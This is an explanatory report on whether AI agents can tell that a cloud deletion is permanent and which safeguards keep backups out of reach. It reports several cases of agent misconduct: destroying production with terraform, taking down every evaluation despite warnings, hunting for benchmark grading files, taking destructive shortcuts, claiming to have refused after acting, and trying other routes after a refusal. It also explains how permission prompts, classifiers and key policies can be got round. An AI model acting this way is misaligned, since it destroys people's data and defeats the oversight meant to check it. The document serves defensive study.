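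What an agent writes before running a command is somewhat better evidence than what it writes afterward, because it can't be an excuse for a result that hasn't happened yet. For example, Claude argued for `terraform destroy` at DataTalks.Club before running it, although its exact words are uncertain. In his written account, Grigorev quotes Claude as saying the command would be "cleaner and simpler", but in the interview he remembers it complaining that deleting resources one by one was boring. People's memories of these events also change, so the best record is the cloud provider's request log, which shows what the agent requested, when, and with whose credential.

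## Can an agent tell before acting that a deletion is permanent?

Claude's case for `terraform destroy` at DataTalks.Club rested on a wrong belief about which resources the loaded state file listed. An agent needs several facts of this kind before any deletion, and the command itself rarely contains them:

- which resource the request will reach, and in whose account
- which recovery settings apply to that resource today
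- whether the key that encrypts its backups works, and for how much longer
- which copies will survive, and where they are
- who has permission to restore one of them

### One command in five accounts

Suppose the web shop's agent sends this request to Amazon RDS:

`aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier shop-db --skip-final-snapshot --no-delete-automated-backups`

The command deletes `shop-db` without a final snapshot but keeps the automated backups. Its text doesn't identify the account, which AWS determines from the credential. Several accounts can each have a database called `shop-db`, so the same command can have quite different results. The table assumes that no manual snapshots or other copies exist.

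| Account | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Backups kept for 7 days, key working | The agent can restore the database for up to a week |
| B | Backup retention set to zero | The data is gone |
| C | Backups kept for 7 days, but AWS will delete their key in 2 days | The data is gone after 2 days unless someone cancels the key's deletion |
| D | As A, but the agent's role can't restore backups | A colleague can restore the database; the agent can't |
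| E | Deletion protection on | AWS refuses the request |

A careful agent could tell most of these accounts apart with read-only requests. `aws sts get-caller-identity` returns the account number. `aws rds describe-db-instances` returns the backup retention period, the deletion protection setting and the ID of the encryption key, and `aws kms describe-key` returns the key's state. To recognise account D, the agent would also need to check the role's permissions. None of these requests would reveal an independent copy in someone else's account, so the agent may think a deletion is permanent when it isn't. That mistake is safer than thinking a permanent deletion can be undone.

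Whether the agent has the right target is harder to check. The agent can use AWS to confirm that `shop-db` exists and has a week of backups, but not that it is the database the engineer meant. A label such as "production" helps if someone has attached one.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposes a common scale for how far an agent's action can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi also built a program that assigns each tool call to a class and a gate that asks a person before the riskier calls run.

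| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Go ahead |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Go ahead, then tell someone |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
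| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action with several effects gets the highest class of any of them. Because R3 includes changes to availability, deleting a live database would be at least R3 however good its backups are. The program treats a tool it doesn't recognise as R4.

Exact restoration (R1) requires that (1) someone recorded the earlier state in full, (2) the agent already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and (3) no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A cloud deletion can easily fail any of these conditions. The DataTalks.Club deletion failed the second because only AWS could reach the snapshot that saved the data. The PocketOS deletion failed the third once car rental customers arrived and found no bookings.

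The classes apply to a particular environment, so a company can record that its account has backups and move a tool to a less strict class. If that class depends on a copy made just before the call, the program requires confirmation that the copy exists and otherwise returns the tool to the stricter class. But the program doesn't make the copy or check that it is complete. The company could also declare the settings of one account while the agent is working in another.

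### What the tools' own hints leave out

Makers of tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol can already attach hints stating whether a tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, and whether it deals with outside systems. To see how well these hints capture reversibility, Waghmare and Sufi gave draft classes to 536 tools from 20 servers and also converted the hints into classes using a fixed rule. Under this rule, read-only tools became R0, and any other tools that reach outside systems became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not.

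Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118, or about a quarter, had hints that differed from their draft labels. The hints were stricter for 85 tools and more lenient for 33. If an agent had to ask permission for any tool rated R2 or higher, using the hints instead of the draft labels would add 41 tools to the approval list and remove 20, including 14 that the draft labels class as irreversible.

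The hints have no field for a recovery window, for the action that would reverse a call, or for who may perform that action. Even perfectly accurate hints would not show whether a particular deletion is permanent, because that depends on the target and a hint describes only the tool. The same delete tool would have the same hint in accounts A and B. Waghmare and Sufi also found no comparable hints for 55 tools, including seven Terraform tools, so their comparison omits some of the tools most relevant to cloud deletions.

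The draft labels are unreliable too. AI helped to write them, and the only reviewer was Sufi, who checked a sample of 150 tools. An AI proposed most of the review's ratings, and Sufi approved them in batches. Of the 148 tools rated, 75 received the same rating as in the draft, 67 a stricter one and six a more lenient one. The draft seems to have labelled tools R1 ("restorable") too readily, since 31 tools in the sample had that label and the review gave it to only two tools in total. The figure of 118 therefore measures how far two imperfect sets of labels differ, and can't show how often the hints are wrong.

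### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi then estimated how often a gate based on the classes would interrupt an agent. They used 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, from two existing benchmarks. In 949 of the runs, the benchmark designers had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. Waghmare and Sufi counted the calls that the gate would have referred to a person, without rerunning the agent. They could link the planted attack to a particular action in 29 of the runs where it succeeded.

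| Rule | Approvals requested in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions paused, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity calls | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Gate based on the classes | 1,904 | 29 |

The gate's perfect score is weak evidence about deletion, because the gate paused all 11 extra attacks only by treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. In ordinary runs, it asked for approval about 1.6 times on average, almost exactly as often as a rule that ignores reversibility, so the reversibility classes did not spare people any approvals. They might do so in a cloud account where most deletions are recoverable, but nobody has tested that.

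### An undo can erase newer work

Even if an agent knows that it can reverse a deletion, the reversal may do damage. Waghmare and Sufi found this in a set of small experiments on local files and databases. In one, the agent edited a file and someone else then edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased that person's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved, edited and current versions, removed only the agent's change. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

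A database test had a similar result. The agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo dropped the table along with the new row. The database then matched its original state, so a check that compared only the before and after states would have passed.

The web shop could lose orders this way. If the agent deletes `shop-db`, replaces it with an empty database and leaves the site running for six hours, customers' new orders will go into the replacement. Switching the site to a restored copy of last night's backup would then leave it without those orders unless someone copies them across. After the first new order, restoring the backup is therefore no longer enough to undo the deletion cleanly, however many days the provider allows for recovery.

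These experiments covered local files, Git, small databases and browser tabs. Waghmare and Sufi didn't delete any cloud resources, so their results show how an undo can go wrong but not how often it does on AWS or Azure.

### Undo levels in agent runtimes

A runtime is the program that carries out an agent's requests, and some runtimes assign an undo level to every tool. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe one that they built at Amazon. It has four levels:

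- read-only
- reversible
- agent-reversible, where the runtime can restore the agent's own work but others may already have seen the effect
- irreversible

A tool's level is the weakest among the kinds of access it uses. The agent may use the tool without review if the runtime can undo the tool's effects or a person has limited the tool's reach in advance. L3M saves a file's old contents before each edit. A computer-checked proof shows that L3M can restore those contents, provided Git's storage returns what it stored.

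This protection covers only the local machine. The component that signs requests to AWS has no entry in L3M's table of undo levels, so L3M treats it by default as irreversible and unlimited in reach. Under the standard settings, every call to a tool that uses this component goes to review. This default is sensible, but it treats a tool that lists buckets the same as one that destroys a key.

L3M's review can miss that a deletion is permanent because the second model, which does the reviewing, isn't given the account's recovery settings. It reads the tool's name, its arguments and the agent's stated reason, then judges whether the call is safe. If the two models still disagree after a short exchange, L3M asks a person, or refuses the call if nobody is there. But both models could approve the RDS command above without knowing whether they were in account A or B.

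Other designs have the same limit. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes that the runtime save the state of anything an agent is about to destroy, but concedes that this may not work for calls to outside services and recommends human approval for irreversible ones. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse a call, and rejects the call if it scores too low for reversibility. For cloud resources, such a search would have to recognise that creating a new database doesn't restore a deleted one.

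### STRATUS and the rule that every change needs an undo

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system that repairs faults in Kubernetes clusters and can undo its own changes. STRATUS refuses any action it cannot undo, or replaces it with a reversible one, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It records each change on a stack and, if a repair fails, reverses the changes from newest to oldest.

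To decide whether a repair has failed, STRATUS scores the severity of the system's problems before and after a batch of up to 20 commands:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. STRATUS keeps the batch if severity ends no higher than it was before, and otherwise undoes it. Chen and colleagues give the example of moving work off a faulty machine, which raises severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. An update with a faulty program raises severity from 15 to 30, so STRATUS reverses it and severity returns to 15.

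Being able to undo its actions made the agent STRATUS better at repairs. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it fixed nine of 13 faults in a benchmark called AIOpsLab. It fixed only three when it could retry but couldn't undo the changes from its previous attempt, and two when it had a single attempt.

The severity score can miss a harmful deletion. If the agent deletes an old backup, no alert goes off, no service guarantee is broken and every machine stays healthy, so severity doesn't change and STRATUS keeps the result. Only its rule against actions without an undo could prevent the deletion, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive actions. They also describe perfect undo as a practical challenge in complex cloud systems. STRATUS often undoes a change by returning Kubernetes objects to their recorded settings, which, like a revert in Git, wouldn't restore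 data on a deleted disk.

The literature review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) lists this kind of rollback among the recommended practices for agents, but notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

### What AI companies report about their models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. These include causing data loss, making unauthorised transactions and getting around controls. The card's overview of the results gives no separate rate for data loss.

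OpenAI does give figures for a related test, in which it gave each model a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether the model went beyond the target it had permission to work on. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%. This is a large improvement within one generation, but a model that passes n independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or about 3% after a hundred trials. OpenAI also cautions that models sometimes realise they are in a test.

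An agent can also stay within its authorised target without recognising that a deletion is permanent. If it is told to delete `shop-db`, deleting `shop-db` is within its task whether or not backups exist.

Some of Astra's progress may be catching up to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Sol had been a lot worse than those models on prompt injections and destructive actions, according to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

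*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case in which someone asked the model to end one evaluation and it took down every evaluation for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. The model misjudged what its command would affect, a mistake much like the one at DataTalks.Club. This is one episode with an earlier model, so it can't show how often current models make such mistakes.

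### Benchmarks of agents that run infrastructure

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents full administrator rights on test machines, without human approval of their commands. It tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 repair and set-up tasks, three times each. Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 scored highest, averaging 89.2% with perfect results in 28 of 36 attempts.

A language model then reviewed the 16,511 recorded commands for dangerous behaviour and flagged 27. Most flags were for agents searching for the benchmark's grading files. Three were for destructive shortcuts, one by Grok 4.5 and two by Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. These shortcuts included deleting live data from one copy of a distributed database and wiping a machine to force it to rejoin its cluster. Gao and colleagues don't treat their counts as a measure of risk. They had logs for only 515 of the 648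 scheduled attempts, and a command without a flag was not necessarily safe.

More worryingly, 13 of the 18 combinations damaged the evidence they needed while still investigating, in at least one attempt. The task was to recover a database whose latest changes were in a separate log file. Opening the database before copying the log could make the database software process the log and discard what was needed for recovery. An agent can therefore destroy data by inspecting a damaged database before deciding what to do. Asking a cloud service for a resource's settings doesn't carry this risk.

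*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on each of 90 faults in live Kubernetes clusters, with and without minor, unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers. The table shows how often each agent repaired the fault.

| Agent | Model | Without disturbances | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
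| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| STRATUS | Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Clark and colleagues attribute STRATUS's top score to its ability to undo and retry. But Claude Code, which used the same model and had no built-in undo, did better than STRATUS once there were distractions.

The agents in SREGym ran between 19 and 28 read-only commands, on average, before their first change. They mostly inspected running programs and their settings, which help explain a fault but don't show whether a disk will survive a deletion. To find that out, an agent has to read the reclaim policy on the persistent volume. The agents also repaired the fault in 22% to 62% of runs where their first diagnosis was wrong, so a successful repair is weak evidence that an agent understood what it was changing.

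SREGym's score depends on whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) scores how well agents find the cause of a fault, not the changes they make. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general weakness. It surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory and finds that rollback is the rarest capability. The benchmarks it discusses don't score whether an action can be undone, so a permanent deletion can count as a correct answer.

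*AgentAbstain* (2026) comes closer to the question because it tests whether agents recognise when they should not act. In some cases the reason not to act is in the instructions, and in others the agent has to discover it while using its tools. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

None of these tests appears to keep the command the same while varying whether the data is recoverable, or to include the deletion of an encryption key. A suitable test could give an agent the same request in accounts A and B, many times over, and calculate:

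discrimination = P(agent stops | permanent) − P(agent stops | recoverable)

The score is the percentage of permanent deletions an agent stops before, minus the percentage of recoverable deletions it stops before. An agent that always stops or never stops scores zero. One that stops before 95% of permanent deletions and 90% of recoverable ones scores five percentage points, because it is cautious but barely distinguishes between the two. A test that counts only destructive actions would rate this agent highly.

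### Learned caution or facts from the service

The case for relying on better models has some merit. OpenAI cut one kind of overreach from 48% to 0% in a single generation, and neither Claude Fable 5 nor Claude Opus 5 received a flag in InfraBench. Models also learn a lot from manuals, such as which services keep deleted files by default. A model could plausibly learn to pause before every deletion.

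Pausing before every deletion slows the work, though, and a model can't avoid the delay by interpreting the command's text better. Suppose a share p of deletions that look the same are permanent, each mistaken permanent deletion would cause a loss of L, and stopping to ask a person causes a loss of c. An agent that can't tell which deletions are permanent should ask whenever p × L is greater than c, so its expected loss per deletion is the smaller of p × L and c. If the agent first looks up the settings, at a loss of k, and asks only when the deletion is permanent, its expected loss is k + p × c.

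With p at 10%, L at $50,000, c at $20 and k at one cent, an agent without the facts should ask every time, at $20 per deletion. An agent that looks them up prevents the same losses for about $2 per deletion on average, because a lookup costs much less than an interruption. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the person asked always decides correctly and that a recoverable deletion costs nothing.

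A model's knowledge can also be out of date. Railway changed its API within days of the PocketOS deletion, so a model trained on the old manual would have the wrong rule. Account administrators can also change recovery settings at any time.

The facts therefore have to come from the service, and the most useful precaution a model can learn is to request them. Cloud providers could make this easier. An agent now has to combine answers from several services, and it often learns the final recovery date only after sending the delete request. Kubernetes offers a dry run, which STRATUS uses to catch errors before it changes anything, but a dry run of a namespace deletion doesn't list the disks that would be deleted too. A better preview would list the copies that would survive, the key each one needs and the last date the customer could restore them. Without such a preview, an agent that can't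 find any one of these facts should assume that the deletion is permanent and ask before going ahead.

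## Which safeguards stop one set of credentials from destroying data and backups together?

However badly an agent misjudges a deletion, it can do only what its credentials allow. A company can therefore work out in advance whether a mistake could be permanent. It lists every credential the agent holds or could obtain, including tokens in files on the same machine, roles that its own role can take on and any credential it may create. If D is everything those credentials can delete between them, the data can survive any mistake by the agent as long as

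some copy c exists with c ∉ D and key(c) ∉ D

where key(c) is the key that decrypts the copy. "Delete" here includes anything with the same effect, such as overwriting a file or adding a lifecycle rule.

The web shop fails this test because the engineer's credential can delete the database, the snapshot, the bucket and `shop-key`. Taking more snapshots wouldn't help. PocketOS would also have failed, but only if somebody had thought to check the token stored in an unrelated file.

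The test also separates settings, which the agent's own credential can switch off, from limits, which no request from that credential can change. Deletion protection is only a setting if the agent can modify the database. AWS's sample policy for blocking the deletion of recently used keys is easy to mistake for a limit. As written, it denies disabling the key and scheduling its deletion, but doesn't deny `kms:PutKeyPolicy`, the permission to edit the policy itself. An agent with that permission could remove the block and then delete the key. The policy becomes a limit if an administrator outside the account denies the agent that permission.

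The safeguards below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

### Instructions and confirmation prompts

An instruction such as Lemkin's code freeze works only if the agent follows it. A confirmation prompt is better, because the program running the agent waits for a person to answer. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

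According to Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's results, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Approval fatigue reduced the rate from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once testers had answered 50 or more prompts, and asking more often makes the fatigue worse.

The design of approval prompts is part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear (some had both problems). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action, with stronger warnings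 for actions that are hard to reverse. It also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so a user who rejects one delete command may soon see the same deletion in a different form.

Anthropic has a classifier, a separate model that judges each command, do most of the reviewing. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and didn't get tired. The testers did far worse, although Anthropic sells the product and selected the commands for the test. The other 116 commands got through. If each dangerous command has an independent 11% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n gets through is 1 − 0.89ⁿ, which is 69% for ten commands. Screening makes accidents rarer, but backups still need protection from the commands it misses.

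### Reviewing a saved Terraform plan

People seem to read plans more carefully than single commands. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Those plans cover a whole piece of work and are not Terraform plans, and users may reject them for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, it is easier to take one document seriously than a long series of prompts.

Terraform can apply exactly the plan that someone reviewed. `terraform plan -out=review.tfplan` saves a plan, and `terraform show review.tfplan` prints it. `terraform apply review.tfplan` then makes those changes without asking for confirmation, but refuses if the state has changed since the plan was saved. At DataTalks.Club, a reviewer who read the destroy plan would have seen the production database in it. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself, according to alexeyondata.

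Reviewing a Terraform plan limits the agent only if the agent's credential can read resources but not change them, and a person or pipeline holds the credential used to apply the plan. Otherwise the agent can make a second plan and apply it without review. Even an attentive reviewer can miss the loss of backups, because the plan lists the database but not the automated backups that AWS will delete along with it. Terraform review also doesn't cover commands sent directly to AWS or Kubernetes.

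Most of the delay from waiting for a reviewer is avoidable. That delay is the usual objection to review, since speed is what makes the agent worth using. Terraform can print a saved plan in a machine-readable format, so a pipeline can apply harmless plans immediately and hold for review any plan that deletes or replaces a database, bucket, disk or key. The reviewer then has only a few plans a month to read.

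### Narrow, short-lived credentials

A credential's scope limits what an agent can damage, and a forgotten copy can remain usable until it expires. Railway's narrowest tokens cover a single environment, such as staging, according to Abdelwahab. The PocketOS agent's request would have failed with one of those tokens.

A short lifetime would have helped with a token left in a file for months, but it wouldn't have stopped an agent from misusing a token it had just received, since the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's own server for agents issues short-lived tokens after the customer approves particular projects in a browser, and stores none on disk. An agent that also has a command line can still search the machine for another token, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

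It is therefore worth running the agent somewhere without the engineer's files, such as a sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted access). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. This takes little work for an agent that only touches the test project.

An agent with a narrow credential can still grant itself more access if it is allowed to create roles or edit policies. AWS's permissions boundaries prevent this by capping what a role can do, whatever other policies it has.

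### Denying deletion, purging and key destruction

An agent that maintains production needs wide permissions, so narrowing its scope only goes so far. The company can instead deny the few actions that destroy data. Some of them have names that don't mention deletion:

| Permission | Why an agent could lose data with it |
|---|---|
| `rds:DeleteDBInstance`, `rds:DeleteDBSnapshot` | Deletes a database or a manual snapshot |
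| `rds:ModifyDBInstance` | Turns off deletion protection, or sets backup retention to zero |
| `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` | Permanently deletes one version of a file |
| `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration` | Adds a rule that deletes files later |
| `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion`, `kms:DisableKey` | Makes data unreadable |
| `kms:PutKeyPolicy` | Removes the key's own protections |
| `Microsoft.KeyVault/locations/deletedVaults/purge/action` | Ends an Azure key vault's recovery window |

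Denying `rds:ModifyDBInstance` also blocks routine work such as resizing a database, so some teams will have to either accept the risk of allowing it or send those changes through a reviewed plan.

A deny rule is safest in a policy that covers a whole organisation (a company's group of accounts), because a credential inside one account can't edit it there. AWS provides a sample policy that blocks requests to disable an encryption key, schedule its deletion or edit its policy unless the sender has used multi-factor authentication, which requires a code from a device as well as a password. This stops an agent that finds an ordinary access key, but not one that works inside an engineer's session after the engineer has entered the code, because AWS attaches the authentication to the session and can't distinguish the agent's requests from the engineer's.

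AWS's second sample, which attaches the rule to the keys themselves, also denies `kms:CancelKeyDeletion` without multi-factor authentication, so a script that automatically cancels key deletions would fail. A company that wants such a script can leave that action out of the denial.

AWS's policies don't control who may delete a Kubernetes namespace. In Kubernetes's standard permission system, rules can grant permissions but not deny them, so the administrator has to make sure that none of the agent's roles allows it to delete namespaces.

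### Resource locks and organisation-wide rules

Some safeguards, such as Google Cloud's liens, block deletion of a resource until someone removes them. According to Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock*, locking a bucket's retention policy automatically places a lien on the project that contains it. But the project's owner can remove the lien, so an agent with the owner's credential needs only one more command to get past it. Azure's delete locks have the same weakness.

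Organisation-wide rules are stronger because changing them requires a role that few people need. Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* describes two for encryption keys:

- A minimum wait before destruction, of 7, 15, 30, 60, 90 or 120 days. It applies only to new keys, so an old key with a one-day wait keeps it.
- A requirement to disable a key version before scheduling its destruction.

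Requiring a key to be disabled before it can be destroyed is a weak safeguard if one credential can do both. Google Cloud's manual advises users who can't destroy a key version to try disabling it first, and an agent whose attempt fails will probably find that advice. The rule becomes useful when the company gives one role permission to disable keys and another permission to destroy them, which requires custom roles. An agent could then propose destroying a key by disabling it, and a person with the other role would decide whether to destroy it.

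Providers sometimes make an optional safeguard mandatory. Azure's purge protection is optional, but Microsoft's *Configure and manage soft delete in Azure Backup* says that soft delete for backups is now enforced by default and that customers can no longer change it in the web portal. Microsoft's edition for Azure in China still lists an exception for one type of vault, so customers may want to check that their vault is covered before relying on soft delete.

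### Backups in a separate account under a separate key

A backup copy in a separate account stays out of the agent's reach even when every safeguard in production has failed. AWS recommends three kinds of account for recovering from an attack, and the design also suits agents' mistakes. Production accounts run the company's systems. A recovery account owns the backups and does nothing else. A third environment has no network path to production, and engineers restore and check backups there before anyone uses them.

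If the company manages the backup key itself, AWS suggests keeping that key in yet another account, preferably in a different organisation. The web shop would need only one backup account, with a key that the production credential can't delete, to pass the test at the start of this section.

The separation between production and backup accounts is easy to undo by accident. A production role that delivers copies to the backup account may also be able to delete them. That role should only be able to add backups. An engineer who keeps credentials for both accounts on one laptop gives any agent running there access to both. Administrators of the organisation's management account can also bypass the separation by closing the backup account.

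The main objection to a second copy is its cost. AWS now lets customers send backups of many services to an isolated vault without first storing them in an ordinary one. This saves the cost of a duplicate but leaves only one backup, and AWS still recommends additional copies in other regions for greater resilience. A company with a tight budget could back up its orders and customer records this way and leave out anything it can rebuild from them, such as search indexes and caches.

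### Retention locks that administrators cannot shorten

Keeping a backup in a separate account doesn't protect it from a credential that belongs to that account. The storage service itself has to block deletions made with such a credential. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for locking files in S3.

In governance mode, nobody can delete a locked version or shorten its lock without the permission `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention`. The request must also include a header to bypass the lock. AWS's web console adds this header automatically, so a person with the permission can delete a locked version there without noticing that it was locked. An agent on the command line has to add the header deliberately, but it might do so if it treats the refusal as an error to fix.

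In compliance mode, no user can delete the version or shorten its lock, not even the root user, who has full control of everything else in the account. The only way to delete the version early is to delete the whole AWS account.

Object Lock requires versioning and protects individual versions. A plain delete still succeeds and adds a delete marker, so a website's photos can disappear until someone removes the markers. Nobody can suspend versioning on a bucket that has Object Lock, which prevents the cost-saving mistake described earlier.

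The standard lock has a gap that is easy to overlook. A 30-day lock counts from the upload, so an invoice uploaded in January has no protection in March. AWS's newer option, an event hold, fixes this. While the hold is on, nobody can permanently delete the version. When someone releases it, S3 sets the end of the lock to

lock ends = max(minimum date, release time + duration)

where the minimum date is optional. With a 30-day duration, even a ten-year-old invoice stays safe for 30 days after an agent releases its hold. S3 can also send a notification when someone changes a lock, which gives the engineers nearly the whole month to react.

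AWS's backup service has similar modes for vaults, the containers that hold its backups. Users with the right permissions can remove a governance lock. A compliance lock becomes permanent after a grace period of at least 72 hours, during which an agent could still remove it. According to AWS, a command that omits the grace period parameter creates a governance lock, so an agent that leaves it out gets the weaker protection without any error.

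AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a stricter type of vault that is always in compliance mode and keeps its backups in an account AWS owns. In AWS's example, the lock date is the same as the creation date, so there appears to be no grace period.

| Lock | Who can end it early | What can still destroy the data |
|---|---|---|
| S3 Object Lock, governance | Anyone with the bypass permission | That permission, loss of the key, or deletion of the account |
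| S3 Object Lock, compliance | Nobody | Loss of the key, or deletion of the account |
| AWS backup vault, governance | Anyone with permission to remove the lock | That permission, loss of the key, or closure of the account |
| AWS backup vault, compliance | Nobody, after the grace period | Loss of the key, or 90 days after closure of the account |
| AWS air-gapped vault, with AWS's own key | Nobody | The end of the period after closure of the account |
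| Google Cloud locked bucket | Nobody | An owner who removes the lien and deletes the project |

### Whether a locked backup survives the loss of its key

On AWS, locking a file doesn't protect the key that encrypts it. AWS's *Object Lock considerations* warns that locked files may become unreadable if someone deletes that key. If the web shop locks every invoice in compliance mode for seven years and the agent destroys `shop-key`, the shop will keep paying to store unreadable invoices until the locks expire.

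The air-gapped vault protects backups from key deletion by default because it encrypts them with a key that AWS owns and the customer can't delete. A company can choose its own key instead when it creates the vault, but it can't change the key afterwards. AWS advises against using a key from the same account as the vault, except for testing.

Google Cloud doesn't let customers destroy a key version that encrypts locked files whose retention period hasn't ended. This applies whether the lock is on the whole bucket or on individual files. AWS could sensibly offer the same protection.

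The rule creates a problem for companies that must erase data and rely on crypto-shredding to do it. On AWS, a company that gives each client a separate key can still crypto-shred locked backups. On Google Cloud, it has to wait for the lock to expire, as it does on AWS if the vault uses AWS's own key. A backup under a separate key also survives the destruction of the original key. None of these designs fully satisfies both the need to protect backups and the need to erase data. A lock of a few weeks is a reasonable compromise for most personal data, since it is long enough to discover an agent's mistake. But for records that the law requires a company to keep, destroying the key early could itself break the law.

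Locks also protect data that was locked by mistake. AWS lets customers lock a file for up to 100 years, and it keeps a backup forever if the backup's retention is set to "Always" and its vault is permanently locked. At an illustrative $25 a month per terabyte, storing ten locked terabytes for a century would cost $300,000. A bucket policy can set a maximum retention period, and any agent allowed to lock files should be subject to such a limit. Testing locks in governance mode first is another inexpensive precaution.

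A badly chosen retention limit can stop backups. If a vault's minimum retention is 30 days and the backup schedule sets retention to seven days, each new backup job fails.

### Approval by several people

Requiring two people to approve a deletion gives little protection if both only skim the request. If each reviewer independently stops 13.6% of dangerous commands, the rate in Anthropic's test, two reviewers together stop about 25% (1 − 0.864²). They may do worse if each assumes the other is checking. The stronger benefit of requiring two approvals is that no single credential is enough to delete anything, so an agent that finds one person's token can't finish the deletion. Google's split between disabling and destroying a key works this way.

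AWS's multi-party approval governs recovery, not deletion. A company chooses a team of approvers and links it to an air-gapped vault. If the company loses the account that owns the vault, someone can request access from a clean account, and the backups become available there once enough approvers agree, as AWS's *Amazon Backup adds new Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes. This would help a company whose agent had closed the account or locked everyone out. The compliance lock stops the backups from being deleted in the meantime.

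### Restore tests

All these copies are worth little if nobody can restore them. Grigorev admits that he had never fully tested his restores before the DataTalks.Club deletion. He now does so every night:

1. At 2 a.m. AWS makes the usual automated backup.
2. At about 3 a.m. a small program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
3. Another program counts the rows in one table to check that the database works.
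4. The program stops the new database, so that Grigorev pays only for its storage, and deletes the previous night's copy.

This gives him a spare database no more than about a day old. It also tests the key, because AWS can't restore an encrypted backup without it. Testing nightly makes T one day in the earlier formula, so even the shortest waiting period AWS allows before deleting a key leaves about six days to cancel the deletion.

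The row count is a weak check because an empty table restores without error and returns zero. The program should therefore compare the count with the previous night's and raise an alarm if it falls sharply. The program also needs permission to delete databases. Because an agent could find this credential too, that permission should cover only the test copies.

AWS has a service that runs scheduled restore tests, and it warns that backups of different services may be from slightly different times. The web shop's restored database might list an invoice that is missing from the restored bucket, and testing only one of them wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

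### Four mistakes in the web shop

The table shows how each safeguard, used alone, would affect the outcome of four mistakes by the web shop's agent. The shop runs on AWS except in the row on Google's key rule, and the agent uses the engineer's credential unless otherwise noted.

| Safeguard | `terraform destroy` on production | Namespace `shop` deleted | Every version in `shop-files` deleted | `shop-key` scheduled for deletion |
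|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation prompt | May prevent | May prevent | May prevent | May prevent |
| Reviewed plan that only a person can apply | Prevents, if the reviewer notices | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Credential for the test project only | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents |
| Organisation-wide denial of the deletions listed above | Prevents loss of the database, files and key | No effect | Prevents | Prevents |
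| Google's minimum wait for keys | Delays loss of the key | No effect | No effect | Delays |
| Backups in a separate account under a separate key | Repairs | Repairs, if they include the disks | Repairs | Repairs |
| Object Lock on the bucket, compliance mode | Prevents loss of the files, but not of their key | No effect | Prevents | No effect |
| Air-gapped vault with AWS's own key | Repairs | Repairs the disks' data | Repairs | Repairs |
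| Nightly restore test of the database | Repairs the database, if someone rescues the key | No effect | No effect | Reveals the mistake within a day |

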